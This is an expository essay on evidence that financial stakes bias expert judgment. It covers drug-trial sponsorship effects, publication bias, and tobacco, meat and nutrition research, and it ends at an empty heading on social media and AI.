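# Evidence that financial stakes bias expert judgment, and what it predicts for AI researchers who hold equity

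## What a financial stake is, and how bias is measured

Experts in medicine, finance and artificial intelligence often have a financial stake in what they judge. A doctor who tests a drug may hold shares in its maker, a banker may keep most of their family's savings in the bank's stock, and many researchers who assess an AI company's models receive part of their pay in its shares. How much should a financial stake lead other people to discount an expert's judgment?

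Medical researchers, economists and psychologists have studied for decades how financial stakes affect expert judgment, mostly by looking at doctors and drug companies. Their estimates of bias depend on what they count as a stake and what they treat as the unbiased judgment.

### Conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which many medical journals use as guidance for reports of randomised trials, defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The wording comes from the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on American medicine. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such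 as valid research or a patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, but also promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most policies concentrate on money. The National Academies justify this on the grounds that money is easier to measure and so easier to regulate fairly, not that it corrupts more than ambition does.

By this definition, a conflict is a feature of a person's situation. It exists from the day they receive the shares, whether or not the shares ever affect their judgment. Such conflicts are common. Hopewell and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 trials from 2015 in which 57% had at least one author who declared a financial conflict, so a reader who excluded every conflicted trial would have lost more than half of the sample.

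The National Academies expect the risk of undue influence from a conflict of interest to grow with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the expert's discretion. They would generally measure the value against typical income in the profession, and some AI researchers hold equity worth many times their salary. A trial's principal investigator, who decides which patients may enter, whether the drug caused a side effect and which statistical analysis to run, has much more discretion than a technician who follows a standard procedure.

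### Four kinds of stake

Hopewell and colleagues list grants, salaries, stock, options, lecture fees and patents together as financial ties. Separating these ties by what their payoff depends on helps in measuring bias.

Suppose a company is about to learn from a trial whether its new heart drug works, and one expert has four ties to the company. It once bought the expert dinner, paid the expert $5,000 for a lecture, and gave the expert's university $500,000 for research in the expert's laboratory. The expert also owns $200,000 of its shares. If the trial fails, the shares lose value, but the expert has still had the dinner and keeps the fee, and the university keeps the grant.

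Gifts, fees and grants can still bias judgment through the expert's relationship with the company, by creating goodwill, the hope of another invitation, or a need to renew a laboratory's funding. Further payment depends on whether the company likes the answer the expert gives. A shareholder, by contrast, gains when the favourable answer prevails, whoever gives it, and nobody at the company has to notice or reward the shareholder's opinion. Grants also differ from fees in that they go to an institution. The National Academies regard consulting income that an individual keeps as more worrying than money that a university receives and hands out under its own oversight.

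The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, makes much the same distinction. Its disclosure rule for people who run clinical trials has a category for compensation that could be higher if the result is favourable (*Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators*, 1998, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). Equity in the sponsor is the only one of the four stakes above in this category, which also includes royalties on sales and any fee that the sponsor promises to raise for a good result. Grants, retainers and honoraria are in a separate category, which has a $25,000 threshold. The threshold for shares in a listed company is $50,000, but there is none for shares in a private company, because they have no public price. The duty to disclose covers outside investigators, while the sponsor need only identify its own employees as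 employees.

Clinical trial results can change a shareholder's wealth within a day. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort et al., 2022) matched 13,807 trial outcomes from 2000 to 2020 to the share prices of 379 listed US companies. It measured abnormal returns, the part of a day's price change that general market movements do not explain. On the day the results came out, the sponsor's shares rose by 0.46% on average if the trial had met its main goals and fell by 1.97% if it had missed them. Early positive results, which surprise investors more, brought a rise of 5.31%.

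These averages understate what is at stake, because the share price before the result already reflects investors' guess about it. If investors give success a probability *p*, and success would make the shares worth *V* per cent more than failure would, then good news lifts the price by (1 − *p*)*V* and bad news lowers it by *pV*. The sizes of these two moves add up to *V* for any *p*. Here *V* is about 2.4%, or some $4,900 on the expert's $200,000. This estimate is rough because the successes and failures came from different trials at different firms.

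Share-price moves vary widely around the average. With other features of the trial held constant, Singh and colleagues found moves 8.32 percentage points larger at early-stage biotechnology firms, which often have a single promising product, than at big pharmaceutical companies. Moderna's shares rose 35% in one day in May 2020 on early data for its Covid vaccine. Cho, Singh and Lo (2024), in *How does news affect biopharma stock prices?*, examined 503,107 news releases and also found significant falls after setbacks in drug development, with larger swings at biotechnology firms. So a holding of the same dollar value can be a much stronger stake in one company than in another.

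### Bias, and the benchmark that is usually missing

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, defines bias as a systematic error, or deviation from the truth. For expert judgment, a disinterested expert is a more useful standard than the truth. An expert is biased to the extent that their conclusions differ, in a consistent direction, from those a disinterested expert would reach with the same evidence. A single verdict is not enough to tell whether an expert is biased, because honest experts make mistakes in both directions and a biased expert can be right by luck when the evidence is thin.

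A disinterested expert with the same evidence is hardly ever available for comparison, because the people who have seen the most evidence about a new drug or AI system tend to work for the company that makes it. Waiting for the truth to come out does not always help, because many questions take years to settle and some are never settled. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book *Noise* on Maria Shriver's site, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare the problem to looking at a shooting target from behind. You can see how scattered the shots are, but not whether they cluster around the bull's-eye or to the left of it.

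Asking experts about their motives does not settle whether they are biased. According to the National Academies, research involves many small decisions, many of them close calls with plausible reasons on each side, and influence may operate without the person being aware of it. Disagreement with outsiders is also weak evidence of bias, because two disinterested experts who began with different priors (the probability each gave to the claim beforehand) can read the same evidence differently. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) stress that measuring bias requires a model of the optimal judgment to compare with.

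Researchers therefore compare people who have a stake with people who do not, and here they meet a rival explanation called selection. People do not receive stakes at random. Someone who already thinks a technology safe is more likely to join the firm that makes it, and a firm is more likely to hire or pay someone who already likes its product. The gap between the two groups is the sum of two things:

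observed difference = effect of the stake on those who hold it + difference that would exist anyway

Suppose 60 of 100 shareholders call a product safe and 40 of 100 other experts do. If 55 of those shareholders would have said the same without owning shares, the stake accounts for 5 of the 20 extra "safe" verdicts and selection for the other 15. The other experts may not be neutral either, for instance if some turned down a job at the company because they distrusted it. Researchers can't observe the 55 directly, but they have four main ways to estimate it or avoid needing it.

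### Four research designs

**Comparing funders.** Researchers compare the results of studies that a product's manufacturer paid for with the results of other studies of the same product, or the same kind of product. The difference is called the sponsorship effect. The stakes and decisions are real, and there are thousands of studies to count. But the comparison alone can't show what caused the difference. A company may pay for trials it has good reason to expect to win, test its drug against a weak rival, or leave its failures unpublished, and none of this requires biased judgment by the scientist who ran the trial. Funders often take part in the research too. In a survey of 200 fully industry-funded trials, cited by Hopewell and colleagues, funders took part in the design of 87% and the data analysis of 73%.

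In this design, the stake belongs to the funder, and the scientist may own nothing. For this reason TACIT, a tool for judging conflicts in trials that its developers presented at the Peer Review Congress, rates the funders and the main academic researchers separately. The neutral group can also include trials with for-profit funding. In one review that Hopewell and colleagues describe, 26 of 54 trials that reported only non-profit funding also had undisclosed money from a for-profit organisation. Misclassifying trials in this way tends to hide part of any real difference between the groups.

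**Following one person before and after a payment.** This design compares each expert's judgments before and after a payment. Suppose a doctor prescribed a drug to 20 of every 100 suitable patients before a company paid for the doctor's trip, and to 26 afterwards. The doctor's training, temperament and long-standing opinions are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain the change. New evidence might, so a careful study also follows doctors who received no payment. If their prescribing rose from 20 to 23 over the same months, the payment can account for at most three of the six extra prescriptions. Even then, companies may seek out doctors whose interest in a drug is already growing, in which case the payment follows the change of mind it appears to cause.

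One design compares experts' advice with what they do with their own money. Advisers who recommend a fund to clients and also buy it for their own accounts probably believe in it, while those who privately sell it probably do not. This design is the best of the four at separating sincere belief from deliberate misstatement, which the funder comparisons cannot do. But it gives little evidence of where a belief came from. Bankers who kept their own savings invested in a bank that later failed may have become confident because they owned a stake, or they may have bought the stake because they were already confident. Some could not sell, because their employer restricted sales or because selling would have looked disloyal.

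**Assigning the stake at random.** The experimenter gives everyone the same evidence and randomly chooses who earns more if one answer wins. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anyone's earlier opinions, the groups are alike on average, and selection drops out of the equation above. The participants without a stake provide the missing benchmark. Of the four designs, only this one removes selection by construction, but it is less realistic. Experimenters can offer modest sums for an hour or so, often to volunteers judging an unfamiliar case, but they cannot give half of a profession large shareholdings and follow the effects for five years. The cleanest evidence on cause therefore concerns small stakes. Evidence on very large stakes has to come from the other designs, where selection is harder to rule out.

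### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Much of this research reports its results as one of two ratios. Suppose 40 of 100 neutral studies favour a product and 60 of 100 funded studies do.

The risk ratio is one probability divided by the other, here 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Funded studies are 1.5 times as likely as other studies to favour the product.

The odds ratio starts from odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a favourable result are 60/40 = 1.5 for the funded studies and 40/60 = 0.67 for the neutral ones. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.25. (That the funded odds equal the risk ratio is an accident of these numbers.)

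An odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean that an outcome is 2.25 times as likely. If 60 of 100 funded studies and 40 of 100 other studies are favourable, the odds ratio is 2.25, but the ratio of probabilities, called the risk ratio, is 1.5. Cochrane calls misreading an odds ratio as a risk ratio "quite common" in published reports, and warns that the mistake matters most when the outcome is frequent, with probabilities above about 20%. When an outcome is rare, the two ratios nearly agree. For example, 6 in 100 against 4 in 100 gives a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.53. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives an example with a frequent outcome, in which 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but the risk ratio is only 1.2.

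Favourable conclusions are frequent in most of the literature on financial stakes, so the distinction matters there. A reader who knows the neutral group's probability, *p*₀, can convert one ratio into the other:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio)

With the numbers above, 2.25 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 1.5. The conversion requires *p*₀, so an odds ratio alone is not enough to work out how many verdicts changed.

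Both ratios are based on counts of verdicts, which can change a lot when the underlying judgments change only a little. If many studies are close to the threshold for recommending a drug, a small shift in judgment changes many recommendations. The drug-trial figures that Hopewell and colleagues report may show this effect. Across 75 methodological studies, industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions more often than other research, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51, roughly the range of values that fit the data). Yet a review of eight analyses found that measured treatment effects were only 5% larger in industry-funded trials, with an interval from −6% to 15% that includes no difference. In trials with a high risk of funder influence, the exaggeration was 12% (3% to 19%). The two reviews covered different sets of studies, and authors can also write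 a glowing conclusion about an unremarkable result, so studies close to the threshold are only one possible reason for the gap.

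## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

The risk ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues that is usually cited for the claim that drug companies' money biases research. Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers in which other researchers had compared drug or device studies by funder and, where the papers allowed it, pooled the counts of studies that favoured the product. They did not re-examine the trials themselves.

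Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For side effects, they could pool only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

In six of the papers in the Cochrane review, researchers had checked whether each study's conclusions agreed with its results. The two agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). This is the part of the review that comes closest to a test of expert judgment, because the data are already in when somebody writes the conclusion. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found a mismatch in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol. Industry-sponsored studies measured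 smaller benefits than the others, yet 18 of 19 concluded in the statin's favour, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

Lundh and colleagues also asked whether industry trials were worse trials, using a standard checklist. It covers whether chance really decided which patients got the drug, whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report omitted outcomes that the investigators had planned to measure. Industry trials did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was taking what, and Lundh and colleagues found no difference on the other items. So the flaws on the checklist can't explain the gap. But the checklist doesn't cover badly chosen comparators or unpublished trials.

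Researchers disagree about how strong the review's evidence is. Its senior author, Lisa Bero, said that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017), but the review itself grades the evidence on efficacy results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. A writer on Absolutely Maybe, a blog hosted by the publisher PLOS, objects that the review does not define sponsorship precisely or separate large sums from small ones. The philosopher Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, thinks that reviewers should treat industry funding as a standard risk of bias in its own right. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt disagree in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*.

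### Better drugs and weaker rivals

The main objection to reading the gap as bias is that companies choose which trials to pay for. A company usually tests a drug in small trials first and pays for a large one only if those go well. A public agency may be more inclined to pay when nobody knows the answer. Suppose every trial is run honestly, but for this reason 60% of the company's large trials succeed and 47% of the agency's do. The risk ratio is then 1.28, almost exactly what Lundh and colleagues found.

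A company can also compare its drug with something easy to beat, such as a placebo, an outdated medicine, or a good medicine at too low a dose. The trial still records each patient's outcome correctly, but few doctors need to know how the drug compares with those alternatives.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). These high rates don't settle whether funding biases results, because they could come from biased reporting or from companies rarely starting trials they expect to lose.

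One way around the objection is to compare trials within a meta-analysis, which pools trials of one kind of treatment for one condition, and check whether the commercially funded ones show larger benefits than the rest. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials, and found an overall exaggeration of 5%. The exaggeration was 12% in studies that sorted trials by whether the funder was in a position to influence the work, while studies that sorted them only by who paid showed no exaggeration on average.

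A larger project, COMFIT, has data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports a preliminary analysis of part of the data. It found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), where a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials show larger benefits. A bias of this size can make a drug look much more effective. If independent trials find an odds ratio of 0.80 for some bad outcome, commercially funded ones would find 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The drug would then appear to cut the odds by 28% instead of 20%, a 40% larger benefit.

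Trials within one meta-analysis can still differ in the exact drug, the dose or the comparison treatment. The best evidence on the objection comes from a study that holds both the drug and the comparison treatment constant.

### The same two drugs under different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024, Journal of Political Economy) uses the fact that different organisations often fund trials of the same two drugs. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and, over the next 15 years or so, funded trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's best-selling Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All of these trials assigned patients at random and kept both patients and doctors from knowing who took which drug.

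Three trials are a small sample, so Oostrom repeated the comparison on a much larger set of psychiatric drug trials. The data come from two large meta-analyses of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics (drugs mainly for schizophrenia). The main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients on one treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of the authors, posted the data on its website, or is named in the authors' disclosures or acknowledgements. When Wyeth pays for a trial of Effexor against Prozac, only the Effexor arm is sponsored.

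Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine illustrate the calculation. In trials where its maker was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. Without the maker's involvement, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two leads, or 14 points. Comparing leads instead of the paroxetine response rates alone accounts for the possibility that sponsored trials enrolled patients who would have improved anyway. The neutral benchmark can rest on little data. Here it included only one unsponsored paroxetine arm, compared with 29 sponsored ones.

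Oostrom combined all such comparisons in a regression that compares each drug's results only with its own results in other trials against the same comparison treatment. Depression and schizophrenia have different rating scales, so the regression measures efficacy in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the results vary.

The same drug's lead over the comparison treatment was 0.17 standard deviations larger when it was sponsored, which is about half the average lead of 0.35. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between 0.07 and 0.27. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to beat the comparison treatment by a statistically significant margin (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in their trial (the average was 39%).

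The objection about better drugs is partly right. Before accounting for which drugs the trials tested, sponsored arms had an extra lead of 0.38 standard deviations, though part of this arises only because placebo arms never have a sponsor. Comparing each drug with itself reduced the figure to 0.18. Companies also chose weaker comparison treatments, but holding those fixed as well barely changed the estimate. Simple comparisons of funders, like those behind the Cochrane review, can therefore overstate the sponsorship effect considerably, but a substantial effect remained after Oostrom controlled for the choice of drug and comparison treatment.

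Oostrom also separated the drug pairs by who the other funders were. Where some trials had no company funding, the sponsorship effect was 0.16 on an average lead of 0.41. Where companies funded every trial, the effect was 0.25 on an average lead of 0.30. One would expect a larger effect in the second group if each company's trials favour its own drug, because the comparison then adds together two biases in opposite directions. The larger effect also counts against the idea that companies just run more competent trials than universities do.

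The estimate falls to 0.14 after adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market, and to 0.10 when larger trials are given more weight. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be due to chance. The effect tended to be larger for drugs that sold more in the years after approval, as we would expect if the size of the funder's stake matters. But the causation could run the other way, since favorable trials help to sell a drug.

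### Publication bias and trial design

A company can bias the evidence through how it designs and runs a trial, or through which results it publishes. Selective publication, known as publication bias, can badly mislead readers even when every trial is sound. Suppose a company runs eight fair trials comparing its drug with an equally good rival, and by chance its drug wins four and loses four. If the company publishes all four wins but only one loss, readers see a drug that won four trials out of five.

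Oostrom found little sign that trial design produced the effect. For a given pair of drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar lengths, doses and numbers of patients, and the patients were about equally ill at the start. Oostrom also used these features to predict how well each drug would do in each trial, and found that the sponsors' choices would account for only 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could matter much more. The data also omit factors a company could influence, such as how closely staff monitored the patients and how willing the patients were to keep taking their pills.

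The evidence that sponsorship affects publication is clearer. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, each extra standard deviation of lead was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 77 unpublished trials, sponsored drugs did no better than the same drugs without sponsorship, and if anything did worse.

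To estimate how much this matters, Oostrom added 77 unpublished trials to the analysis. Counting each one once cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. Most unpublished trials are never found, though. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. If each of the 77 stands for four unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If the whole collection is only a quarter of the trials that took place, and the missing ones resemble the 77, it falls by about 90%.

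Oostrom concludes from this that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect, while describing the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. The conclusion is plausible, but the available trials explain only a fifth of the effect. The rest of the estimate depends on trials that no outsider has seen, some of which may have no results because they never finished. Any part of the effect that publication bias doesn't explain could come from unrecorded features of trial design, noise or, as Oostrom notes, manipulated data.

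Regulators' files give a more direct view because they include trials that journals do not. The University of Oxford's *New review shows improved transparency in antidepressant drug trials* describes a comparison of FDA records with the published literature for four antidepressants that the agency approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, 15 were negative. Eight of those 15 were either unpublished or published as if they were positive. The other seven (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% of the negative trials of older antidepressants.

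### What happened after registration

If unpublished trials cause most of the problem, making them harder to hide should reduce it. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to enter a trial in a public register before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in the committee's journals. Registration lets outsiders see when a trial has not been published, though it does not force anyone to publish.

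The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant difference. The effect was roughly zero in preregistered trials, but these include only 12% of the arms, and the statistical evidence that they differ from unregistered trials is weaker.

Registration probably explains part of the difference, but Oostrom can't isolate its share because a 2007 US law required companies to report results and attitudes to hidden trials were changing at the same time. Leaving out trials from before 1991 also lowers the estimate for the whole period from 0.17 to 0.10, so part of the difference may reflect unusually large effects in the 1970s and 1980s. The section on safeguards covers other evidence on registration.

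### Whose judgment the sponsorship effect measures

Publication bias arises when an organisation selects which results get published. In the example of the eight fair trials, every investigator could have reported the results accurately and believed only what the data supported, and the published record would still be misleading.

Sismondo argues that the industry exerts most of its influence by controlling the research itself. About 70 to 75% of what drug companies spend on trials goes to contract research organisations, which are firms that run trials for hire, rather than to independent scientists as grants. Company statisticians usually analyse the data, and hired writers often draft the article that academics then sign. On this account, a "sponsored" trial is usually the company's own research, and the conflicts of interest of the academics named on it explain less than people assume.

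People still decide which trials to publish. A manager who leaves a failed trial unpublished may know that it was a fair test, or may sincerely think that the clinics enrolled the wrong patients. Oostrom's data can't distinguish these cases. Published trials can also be misreported. Sismondo cites litigation documents from Forest Laboratories about its antidepressant citalopram, which show that company employees published conclusions the trial data could not support. People also wrote up negative antidepressant trials as positive.

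How a reader should correct for a financial stake depends on what it biases. If the stake affects only which trials are published, each published trial may be sound, but the reader needs to know how many others were run. An investigator whose trial failed could still answer honestly if asked about it. If the stake has biased the investigator's own judgment, that answer would be biased too, and publishing every trial would not fix this.

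The figure of 0.17 standard deviations, about half of a typical drug's lead, measures what a whole company can do to the evidence that reaches the public, so it can't be used to estimate how far a shareholding would move one expert's opinion. Oostrom's definition of sponsorship includes some personal ties, but only 7% of arms count as sponsored solely because of what the authors disclosed, and without those arms the estimate is 0.15. Studies of investigators who own shares in the company whose product they test address the personal stake more directly.

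## Industry-funded research on food, tobacco and technology

Investigators in a randomised drug trial have less room for judgment than most researchers. A protocol written in advance fixes the treatments and the main outcome, and patients are assigned to treatments at random. Researchers who study diet, tobacco smoke or social media often work with people who chose their own habits, and must decide which other differences between them to adjust for. Many also write reviews that weigh dozens of conflicting studies. If funding biases research by influencing judgment, its effect should be larger in these fields. The gap between industry-funded and independent findings is much larger for tobacco and meat than for drugs, but about the same for nutrition research as a whole.

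### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that breathing other people's tobacco smoke causes disease. The added risk is modest. A European study estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, an increase that is hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between households. Reviewers therefore had to use judgment in interpreting the evidence.

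*Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Lisa Bero's chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes a 1998 study in which she and Deborah Barnes examined why 106 review articles disagreed about whether passive smoking is harmful. They considered each review's quality, whether it was peer reviewed, the diseases it covered, its year of publication, and whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. Only industry ties predicted whether a review called passive smoking harmless. The odds of that conclusion were 88.4 times as high when the author had such ties (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

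The chapter's phrase "about 90 times more likely" treats odds as probabilities. If 10 in 100 reviewers without ties called passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88.4 means that 91 in 100 reviewers with ties did so, and even the bottom of the interval means 65 in 100.

Publication bias may explain much of the sponsorship effect in drug trials, but it can't easily explain this gap, because all the authors could read the same published studies. Part of the explanation is how they came to write their reviews. US lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, including notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London. The notes describe a plan to set up teams of scientists in key countries, with American lawyers, to review the literature or do research that would "keep the controversy alive". Lawyers also chose many of the projects the industry funded.

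Between 1989 and 1993 the Center for Indoor Air Research, an industry body, awarded about $11.2 million to projects that a board of scientific advisers had reviewed, and 70% of those projects were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4.0 million to projects that tobacco executives had reviewed, and almost two-thirds of those were about second-hand smoke.

Some of the work went beyond favouring its sponsor and was misleading. Tobacco companies secretly managed a study meant to show that an influential Japanese paper had counted smokers as non-smokers. An industry consultant published the study as its sole author. One of the study's original investigators later reported that the published analysis had left out unhelpful data, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

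So the odds ratio of 88.4 mostly reflects a campaign to find and pay scientists who would dispute the evidence. It is a poor guide to how strongly money would influence an expert with no prior view.

### Meat and health

The meat industry has also paid for a good deal of research, mostly through trade bodies such as the American Beef Checkoff. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) collected 500 studies of meat and human health from 2014 to 2023 for *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* They sorted each study's conclusion as favourable to meat, unfavourable, or neutral and mixed, and looked for declared funding, conflicts of interest and authors who worked for the industry.

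| Industry ties | Studies | Favourable | Neutral or mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funding | 63 | 75% | 24% | 2% |
| No industry funding | 367 | 10% | 28% | 61% |
| Any industry tie | 78 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Unclear whether any tie | 99 | 23% | 24% | 53% |
| No tie of any kind | 323 | 9% | 27% | 64% |

All 16 studies with an industry-affiliated author reached a favourable conclusion. The odds ratio for any industry tie was about 23 before adjustment and 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8) after adjustment for study type and quality score, which was possible for 391 of the 500 studies. The probabilities in the table, 69% and 9%, give a risk ratio of about 8.

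One reviewer classified the conclusions, and a second checked only 10% of them. The limited checking is less of a concern because the classification came before anyone looked up each study's industry ties. Careless errors would therefore affect both groups alike and tend to shrink the gap between them.

The mix of studies is a bigger problem. More than half of the 500 were observational, meaning that researchers recorded what people ate and what happened to them, while the industry-tied group contained more experiments. Diet experiments often last weeks and measure something like cholesterol, whereas observational studies can follow people for decades and count cancers. Teimouri and colleagues also counted a study as favourable if it failed to find an expected harm, so a short experiment that detected nothing could count as favourable whoever funded it. The broad type of study made little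 detectable difference in the adjusted analysis, which counts against this explanation, but the analysis did not adjust for the disease, the kind of meat, or what people ate in its place.

A food, like a drug, can look better in a trial when it is compared with a weak alternative. López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez (2025), in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, looked only at clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and heart disease risk. They point out that industry-funded trials that compare red meat with other animal protein may understate the benefit of eating less red meat. A trial that replaces beef with chicken can easily find no difference where one that replaces it with beans would find some.

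Trials with conflicts of interest had higher odds of a favourable or neutral result (odds ratio 3.75, 1.62 to 8.67). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16.4, because it counts neutral results as good for the industry. According to Oman Observer's *Is red meat bad for your heart?*, 29 of the 44 trials had industry funding. Every independent trial found that red meat raised heart risk or left it unchanged, and every industry-funded trial found that it lowered the risk or left it unchanged. Different comparison diets could produce that pattern even if every measurement were correct.

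### Why the average for nutrition is smaller

Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, pooled eight earlier reports covering 340 studies and found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others. The confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, just includes no difference. The estimate is almost the same as the 1.34 that Cochrane reviewers found for drug research.

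There was even less evidence that sponsored and unsponsored studies differed in their results. Two reports tested whether sponsored studies were more likely to find statistically significant results, and neither found that they were. One report, on soft drinks, found that industry-sponsored studies measured smaller harms. Five reports compared the quality of the studies' methods and found no difference.

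Part of the contrast with the meat review comes from the choice of ratio. The highest possible risk ratio depends on the share of independent studies that are favourable. If 60% of them favour a product, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if every sponsored study is favourable. Only 9% of the independent meat studies were favourable, so a ratio of 8 was possible. But the choice of ratio can't explain the whole contrast. If 60% of independent studies are favourable, a risk ratio of 1.31 means that 79% of sponsored studies are too, and the odds ratio, which has no such limit, would still be only about 2.5.

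The rest probably comes from differences between the literatures. Chartres and colleagues averaged over reports on food-industry sponsorship in general, while the meat review covers one product that most independent researchers judge harmful in some quantity. A trade body that wants favourable research on such a product has to look for the few researchers and methods likely to produce it, whereas the maker of a food that independent scientists already view favourably can fund almost any of them. If so, the size of the gap depends on how far the funder's preferred answer is from the prevailing one, as well as on how loose the methods are. The tobacco reviews also fit this explanation, although three cases are too few to establish it.

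### Paying researchers who already agree

A funder can shift a whole field without changing anybody's mind by funding researchers whose methods already suit it. The philosophers Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection (*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, 2017). Their main example is a class of heart drugs.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats often came before heart attacks, and many hoped that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard advised caution and wanted trials to count deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful about the drugs and counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks rather than years. Drug companies funded the quicker studies. They funded Winkle at first, but cancelled his contracts when he found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. Morganroth,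 whose views had not changed, published many papers and became influential. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths, and one estimate is that they killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Suppose ten researchers each give a heart drug to 100 patients a year. Without the drug, 50% of patients do well. Eight of the researchers measure survival, and 45% of their patients do well. The other two measure whether the heartbeat becomes steadier, and 55% of their patients do well. Together the ten report 470 successes in 1,000 patients, or 47%, and the field correctly concludes that the drug is worse than no treatment.

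Now the drug's maker pays the two heartbeat researchers to treat 600 more patients each. They treat 1,400 patients a year between them, while the other eight still treat 800:

combined success rate = (1,400 × 0.55 + 800 × 0.45) / 2,200 = 51.4%

The drug now looks better than nothing, although all ten researchers have kept their methods and reported their results accurately.

The shift can continue after the funding ends. Newcomers often learn their methods from the most productive laboratories, and the two funded researchers now do 64% of the work. Suppose that newcomers replace retiring researchers until six of the ten count heartbeats. If the company then stops paying and each researcher goes back to studying 100 patients, the combined rate is still 51%.

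In this example, the stake has no effect on any researcher's judgment, and funded and unfunded researchers differ only because of selection. A study that followed each researcher before and after the payment would find no change. Anyone who relied on the published evidence would still be misled.

Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 researchers who shared results and kept testing whichever treatment looked better. The drug lowered the true success rate from 50% to 45%. The company funded anyone whose method favored the drug by more than a set margin. Even modest funding made a community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. When everyone used the same method, the company could not select among them, and its money had no such effect.

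They also added a public agency that gave grants to the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because company money had made the researchers that companies favoured more productive, which helped them win public grants too. The community did better when the agency ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

The simulated researchers accept one another's data without question, whereas real scientists argue about methods, so the model probably overstates how easily a field reaches the wrong conclusion. In the heart-drug case, a better trial eventually settled the question, and several researchers with industry funding helped lead it.

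### Social media and AI

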